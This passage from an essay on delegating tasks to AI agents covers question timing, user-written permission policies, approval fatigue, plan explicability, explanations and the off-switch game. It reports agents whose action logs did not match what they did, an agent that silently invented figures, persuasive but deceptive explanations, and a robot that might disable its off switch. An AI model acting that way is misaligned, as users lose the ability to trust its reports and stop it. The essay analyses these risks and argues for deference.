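Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should settle the goal within its first few actions but can wait somewhat longer to ask about inputs. Their results from repairing code are less clear-cut, since an answer about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% when it came 90% of the way through. A late answer is therefore sometimes worth having, especially if the agent can still change its work.

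When the researchers let agents decide whether to ask questions in simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so about halfway through on average, which is late for a question about the goal. Newer models may time their questions better, but *AM-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, also found that agents seldom ask when constraints are unclear. It advises users to state in advance which changes need their approval.

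### Rules that build up with use

That advice helps only with changes the user can foresee. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. Letting users add rules as problems come up could help with both difficulties.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built such a system for organising university seminars. Its agent keeps track of which speakers have replied, proposes what to do next and drafts emails. The user can inspect and change three things:

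- *policies*, which are plain-language rules, such as to stop contacting someone after three unanswered emails;
- *templates*, which carry her edits to one email over to later ones;
- *stop hooks*, which make the agent pause when a situation falls outside its policies.

Suppose a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy covers this. The agent stops and asks the user. She says Zoom is allowed, and the agent saves her answer as a policy so that it won't have to ask again. In a test on 100 messages, the agent judged correctly 93% of the time whether a message needed the user's attention.

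Users can rehearse with simulated speakers before any real email goes out. One participant said this "forced me to think" about requests for funding or a new date. A rehearsal could also have helped the traveller. If she had seen the agency's name in a trial booking, she would have realised that she cared who sold the ticket.

Ten people used the system in simulation on two consecutive days. They rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they were handing over different kinds of work. The figures are approximate averages.

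| Work handed over | Before the first session | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and keeping track | 5 | 6.5 |
| Drafting emails | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Drafting and sending emails without approval | 3 | 4.3 |

Participants also reported relying on the system more after the second session than after the first (5.75 against 4.90), but they did not become significantly more comfortable letting it send clarification emails without approval. One participant said they would want to check such emails because the plan and the policies usually don't cover them.

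These results fit the idea that people delegate more once they can predict when an agent will stop. But the study had no comparison group, and two days of practice with any reasonable system might also have made people more comfortable. The ratings were also based on simulated emails, so mistakes would not have embarrassed anyone.

Two organisers then used DoubleAgents to arrange two real seminar series and a workshop panel, inviting 27 speakers in total. Each deployment lasted 4 to 12 days. Both organisers had rehearsed for more than two hours, and both said DoubleAgents fitted well into their work. They kept the right to approve every action, so the deployments don't show whether either would have let the agent write to a professor unsupervised.

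### A record after the task

DoubleAgents also produces a daily summary and keeps a history of every email. One participant used the history to confirm what had happened with speakers who had not received a follow-up, and planned to rely on it the next day instead of reading each reply. These records take little of the user's attention while the agent works. They suit tasks where the user can still fix a mistake the next morning, and she can turn what she finds into a new policy.

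A long log is much harder to use. A participant in Zhou and colleagues' test felt confused when checking only at the end, "because I don't know which step to check". *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing what matters most, such as important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent used. The first line of the traveller's summary should name the agency and say it isn't the airline.

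The record also has to be accurate. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was that the agent's list of actions didn't match what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. If the agent writes a summary from its own list, it will repeat such errors, so the software should take details such as the date and the seller from the booking itself.

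### Do questions defeat the purpose of delegating?

People who delegate a task want to stop thinking about it, and every question makes them think about it again. Users in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated needless permission requests among the mildest failures, which suggests that one extra question does little harm. But when an agent asks many questions, people stop reading them.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts or had approved its actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the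 files.

Hyrax also reports a test in which people had to spot dangerous commands among an agent's requests. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that a user at a checkpoint always sees whether the work is right. If her attention falls this sharply, the model overestimates the value of frequent checks.

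An agent can't safely treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, without trusting the agent any more than before.

One response is to have software do the checking. On most Anthropic subscription plans, Claude Code defaults to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. According to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial agents, objects that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they barely control. A classifier built to catch dangerous actions would also have no reason to block a purchase from a legitimate travel agency.

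The objection therefore applies to routine approvals, but not to questions about a few choices that are hard to undo or that only the user can make. The user may still be away when the agent asks. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design for users who check in only occasionally, keeps a question that can wait attached to its task until the user returns.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send their questions to one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks information can search for it or ask the person. While its question waits, the agent can do other parts of the task, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work can be better off asking early, because the person may answer before the agent needs to stop. But each needless question can delay one that only the person can answer. In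 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, and it assigns a fixed penalty to each interruption, so it leaves out the fatigue that makes people careless.

The traveller's agent could send her a single question, whether to buy from the airline or the cheaper agency, and keep comparing flights until she answered. It would not open the agency's form in the meantime.

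## Should an agent follow the expected route or the one it judges better?

An agent can't ask about everything, so it often has to choose between the route its user would expect and one it thinks is better. The traveller's agent may well have been right about the agency. Suppose the agency charged $310 for a seat that cost $390 on the airline's site, and the ticket was valid.

The agent has good reason to use the airline anyway. The traveller has booked there before, so she would quickly spot a wrong date or an odd fee, but at the agency she would have to check everything. She may also have reasons she never mentioned, such as having spent a week chasing another agency for a refund. If the booking fails, she is the one who misses the conference. Oh and colleagues found that when the work is equally good, people tend to prefer an agent that takes as much initiative as they want it to.

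*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses economics to explain why useful delegation needs discretion. A person gains by delegating when the agent is more capable, knows more or has less valuable time. If only the last of these applies, the agent can follow the expected route and the user still gets nearly all the benefit. If the agent knows something the user doesn't, making it follow the user's route wastes that knowledge. The shop owner who asked for a retry module would have charged his customers twice if the agent had built it as he expected. But discretion also lets the agent do harm when its aims differ from the user's, and a user who removes discretion to avoid that risk loses some of the benefit of delegating.

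Korinek and Balwit say that a user has to work out what she wants, convey it, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. The traveller's trouble began at the first step, because she had not realised that the seller mattered. Even a very able, well-intentioned agent would have had to guess what she wanted.

### Putting a price on surprise

Planning researchers call a robot's plan *explicable* if it makes sense to the person watching. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can lower the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot can't move around easily, breaking the bulbs may be its cheapest plan. They propose that the robot should choose the plan with the lowest value of

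cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the person expects

The weight α sets how much a departure from the expected plan counts against the saving. Suppose the expected route costs 12 minutes. Another costs 8 but lies 0.7 from the expected one, on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is completely different. The totals are:

- Expected route: 12 + α × 0 = 12
- Other route: 8 + α × 0.7

In this example, α is the number of minutes the user would give up to avoid a completely unfamiliar route. The agent should take the expected route when 12 < 8 + 0.7α, which means α > 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7. If the user would give up 5 minutes, the other route's total is 11.5 and the agent should take it. If she would give up 10, the total is 15 and the agent should take the expected route.

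The answer also depends on whose losses the agent counts. The robot loses little by breaking the bulbs because someone else has to buy new ones. Similarly, the agency saves $80 only if the traveller's lost miles and the extra checking are worth nothing. An agent rarely knows about all such losses, which seems to me the best reason for a fairly high α. A user has often taken the route she expects before, so she already knows its drawbacks.

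Zhang and colleagues could not measure the distance directly, because they could not observe the plan a person expects. Instead, they had people watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, leaving it unlabelled if they could think of none. The explicability of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label. If we take the unlabelled share as the distance, a ten-step plan with seven unlabelled steps has a distance of 0.7. The researchers trained a model on labelled plans to predict how people would label new ones.

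Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot's least-effort plans and of plans chosen to be explicable. They could make sense of 77.8% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3% in the explicable ones, and rated the plans 6.92 and 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility. In a separate simulation of a rover collecting objects, explicable plans didn't take many more steps. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at about 10%, though the step counts they report are only 6.5% higher on average.

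The traveller's agent would get a perfect score on this measure because opening the agency's site, searching by date, choosing a flight and paying are all clearly steps towards booking a flight. She understood every step but objected to one. Labels of this kind can identify a robot that wanders back and forth for no visible reason, but they miss an agent's choice of a seller the user would have refused.

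### Guessing what the user expects

A robot can match a person's expectations and still leave her unsure what it is trying to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separate two properties that researchers had tended to treat as one:

- *Predictable* motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal.
- *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

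Suppose a robot hand is reaching for one of two bottles that stand close together. The predictable path goes straight to the bottle, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which bottle the robot is reaching for. A legible path takes a slightly odd route, swinging out to the side, away from the other bottle, so that the observer can tell early.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both into scores. They assume that the observer expects an efficient path, so predictability falls as the path's cost C rises:

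predictability = e^(−C)

A motion's legibility is the probability an observer gives to its true goal, averaged over the motion with more weight on the early part. In an experiment with a simulated dot moving towards one of two goals, exaggerating the motion helped people guess the goal only up to a point. When the dot swung out very far, people became less confident and more inclined to think it was heading for neither goal.

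A user who delegates a task normally knows the goal, so she mainly needs the agent to be predictable. Legibility helps when she isn't sure the agent has understood her. For example, if the agent begins by searching only for Thursday flights that land before noon, she can see straight away that it has the day and time right.

*Predictable* has another meaning in planning research. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies it to a plan whose first steps leave few ways to finish, as far as an observer can tell. A price-comparison site is an explicable place to start looking for a flight, but it leads to dozens of sellers, so when the traveller saw her agent open such a site, she couldn't tell where it would buy. To be predictable in this sense, an agent should start with the choices that limit how it can finish, or at least announce those choices early.

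All of these methods need a good estimate of what the user expects, which is hard to get. Dragan and Srinivasa showed people the paths of a dot on a screen, a human arm and HERB, a robot with two arms. The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. To find out why, they asked five new people how they thought HERB would reach for one of two bottles, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would come in from the side because its hand was too big and would otherwise knock over the other bottle. Another expected HERB to grasp the bottle from above.

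Web agents may be easier to predict than HERB because people have booked flights themselves, but people also vary more in what they care about. Even in Zhang and colleagues' rover simulation, where a fixed rule stood in for the human observer, the trained model's estimates generally fell between 50% and 150% of the true score. If an agent makes an error of this size and puts the distance in the earlier example at 0.35 when it is really 0.7, the threshold for α doubles to 11.4, and a user with an α of 8 gets a route she would have turned down.

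### Explaining the route instead

The people who watched the tower-building robot didn't know that some blocks were heavy. If someone had told them, the most efficient plan would have made sense, and the robot wouldn't have needed to change it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) develops this alternative. In the paper, a person and a robot each have a model of the task, covering the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. A plan can be the most efficient one in the robot's model but look wasteful in the person's. The robot can then either choose a plan that fits the person's model or correct that model.

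One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so tucking in the arm first looks pointless. Fetch can explain the extra step with a single fact, that moving requires a tucked arm.

In general, the planner searches for the shortest list of corrections after which

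cost of the plan in the person's corrected model = lowest possible cost in that model

At that point the person can't think of a better plan, so the explanation is complete. The list can be much shorter than a full account of the differences. Chakraborti and colleagues simulated the human's model by deleting parts of the robot's. In two of their three test domains, the models differed in ten places, and correcting one to three of them was enough. In the third, a delivery problem, the planner had to correct four or five of the five differences.

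A short explanation can stop working when the person learns something new. If she later hears that Fetch also has to crouch before moving, she will think the plan is missing a step, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that still works whatever else she learns. The shortest explanation is not always the most useful. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

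No people took part in Chakraborti and colleagues' experiments, and the planner had full access to the "human" model. A real agent would have to guess what its user believes before it could correct her, the same problem Dragan and Srinivasa had with HERB.

This kind of explanation would work if the traveller had a fact wrong. If the airline's site had sold out of the 11:10, her agent could say so in one sentence, and the agency would look much more reasonable. But if she knows all the facts and simply prefers to deal with the airline, the agent's model is the one that needs correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues briefly note that the person may reject the explanation and negotiate, but their method only moves her model towards the planner's.

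Another approach lets her keep her preference. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes turning a user's question about why the planner didn't do something else into a constraint on the problem. If the traveller asks "Why not the airline?", the agent plans again with the airline as the only seller and shows her both prices, $310 from the agency and $390 from the airline. She can then decide whether her preference is worth $80. I think this suits unexpected routes better, because she doesn't have to accept the agent's view of what matters.

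An explanation can also persuade without being true. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's own model, and they acknowledge that without this requirement a planner could deceive the person with explanations that contradict its model. The requirement is easy to enforce when a planner picks its corrections from a list. But an agent built on a language model writes its explanation as ordinary text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches what the agent did. The agent that invented figures for the scanned bills did not mention doing so.

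A true explanation can still mislead. An agent might accurately say, "It's the same seat for $80 less," but not mention that the traveller would have to go through the agency for a refund.

### Accepting a stop

Suppose the agent has neither conformed nor explained, and the user's hand is on the pause button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI system has a reason to let a person stop it. They had in mind the shutdown of a misbehaving system, but the same reasoning applies to a pause button. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

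- act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it;
- tell her what it plans to do, and wait while she allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than either alternative. When the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because her decision gives it information about what she wants.

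Real users make mistakes. Suppose an unfamiliar route has a value of +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the agent defers to a user who never makes a mistake, she blocks every bad route and the value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose she stops 90% of bad routes, but also wrongly stops a share f of good ones. Good routes that she allows contribute 0.8 × 10 × (1 − f), and the bad ones she misses cost 0.2 × 20 × 0.1. Deferring is worth

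8 × (1 − f) − 0.4 = 7.6 − 8f

This is more than 4 when 8f < 3.6, so deferring is better as long as she wrongly stops fewer than 45% of good routes. If waiting for her also reduces this value by 1, the limit falls to 32.5%.

More generally, if she stops a share b of bad routes and a share f of good ones, deferring beats acting alone when 4b > 8f, meaning she is more than twice as likely to stop a bad route as a good one. This is harder with unfamiliar routes, because she may stop a good one only because it is unfamiliar. A good explanation would help her let more good routes through, but one that is merely persuasive makes her let the bad ones through too. If she stops only 20% of bad routes and 10% of good ones, deferring is worth exactly 4, the same as acting alone.

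The result depends heavily on the agent's confidence. If it estimates a 99% chance that its route is good, instead of 80%, deferring is better only when the user wrongly stops fewer than about 1.8% of good routes. An agent that is wrongly sure of itself will therefore see almost no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use.

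Whether the agent has the right to override a stop is a separate question from which choice has the higher expected value. Suppose the user wrongly stops 60% of good routes. Deferring is then worth 2.8, less than the 4 from acting alone, but the agent still isn't entitled to continue after she has paused it. All of these numbers are the agent's own estimates, and an agent that has misjudged a route has probably misjudged them too. More importantly, it is her money and her name on the ticket. She gave the agent its authority and can take it back, even if she is wrong about the agency. If she keeps stopping good routes, the agent can explain them better or ask for standing permission, which she can refuse.

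Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case where an agent should give little weight to an order to stop. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They use this example to show that whether an agent should defer to a human depends on how well that human decides. But a parent, not the toddler, sent the car and would reasonably expect it to stop when told.

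When a user stops the agent, the agent should usually also change its mind about the route. If she stops 90% of bad routes and 20% of good ones, the chance that a route is good drops from 80% to 47% once she has stopped it, and carrying on would have an expected value of about −5.9.

The game is an imperfect model of unexpected routes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out that the human in the game knows how much the action is worth to her and the robot doesn't. The traveller knows whether she minds buying from a stranger, but she doesn't know whether the agency issues valid tickets, and the agent may know more about that than she does. The game also covers only a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch,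 find out more for itself and then decide.

### How well aligned does the agent have to be?

The off-switch game assumes that the agent wants only what is good for its user. People often delegate to others whose interests don't fully match their own, such as a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when such delegation is rational. In their analysis, it depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and which problems and options it has access to, which they call its *reach*.

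In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach, because Bob has access to two boxes that Alice doesn't. Each is equally likely to face any of the boxes they have access to, and opens a box if its average payoff is at least zero.

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Decision | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Open | Both |
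| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0.00 | Open | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Open | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | Open | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score each person by the average loss from wrong decisions minus the average gain from right ones, so a lower score is better. A wrong decision is either opening a box that turns out to be negative or leaving a positive one closed. Bob is no wiser than Alice, but he scores −1.57 and she scores −0.11, so she should let him choose for her.

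If Bob charges a fee, he becomes slightly misaligned with Alice, since he wants the fee and she would rather keep the money. Alice earns 0.67 per box on her own and 1.90 through Bob, so she still comes out ahead if he charges her 1.20.

Herrmann and colleagues use the term "universal delegation" for telling an agent to use its own judgement on *everything*. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that this is rational only if the agent's preferences match the user's very closely. Whenever she would clearly prefer one action to another after learning what the agent believed and wanted, the agent would have to prefer that action too. They think these conditions are rarely met. Delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even if the agent is much less well aligned.

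This suggests that a user should grant discretion separately for different kinds of choice. The traveller's agent can compare hundreds of fares in the time she takes to read three. She can reasonably let it search even if it gives price more weight than she does, because she can look at what it finds. The same bias does more harm when the agent picks the seller. Being able to buy from any seller on the web gives the agent more options, but it also means the agent could buy from the worst one.

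To use the method properly, she would need a rough idea of which problems will come up and how the agent will handle them, and a new user has neither. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that both sides consistently maximise expected value, and they admit that systems built on neural networks may not. Their results are about whether to delegate in the first place, so they don't cover which site an agent should open next when it is halfway through a booking.

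### Routes that no saving can justify

In all of these calculations, a large enough benefit outweighs any objection. With an α of 100, a route at a distance of 0.7 becomes acceptable once it saves more than 70 minutes. But some people have objections that no benefit outweighs. The traveller might refuse to give her date of birth to an unknown company however cheap the ticket is.

Korinek and Balwit note that a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, can't represent every set of preferences. Their example is *lexicographic* preferences, where a person compares options on one consideration first and looks at the next only to break a tie. If privacy comes first for the traveller, price matters only when choosing between sellers that protect privacy equally well.

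Making α very large to get the same effect would also make the agent stick to the expected route in trivial matters. For example, it wouldn't use a different search filter that saved ten minutes, because even a distance of 0.2 would count as 20.

An agent does better to apply the firm limits first and then compare only the routes that remain. But the limits can be hard to find out. The traveller didn't know she had one about sellers until she saw the agency's page, and people sometimes say "never" about things they would accept for $300. So the agent should tell the user about the routes it has ruled out. It could choose freely between the airline's site and her employer's booking site, since she would accept either, and mention that an agency she hasn't used has the same seat for $80 less, in case she wants to tell it to buy that ticket instead.
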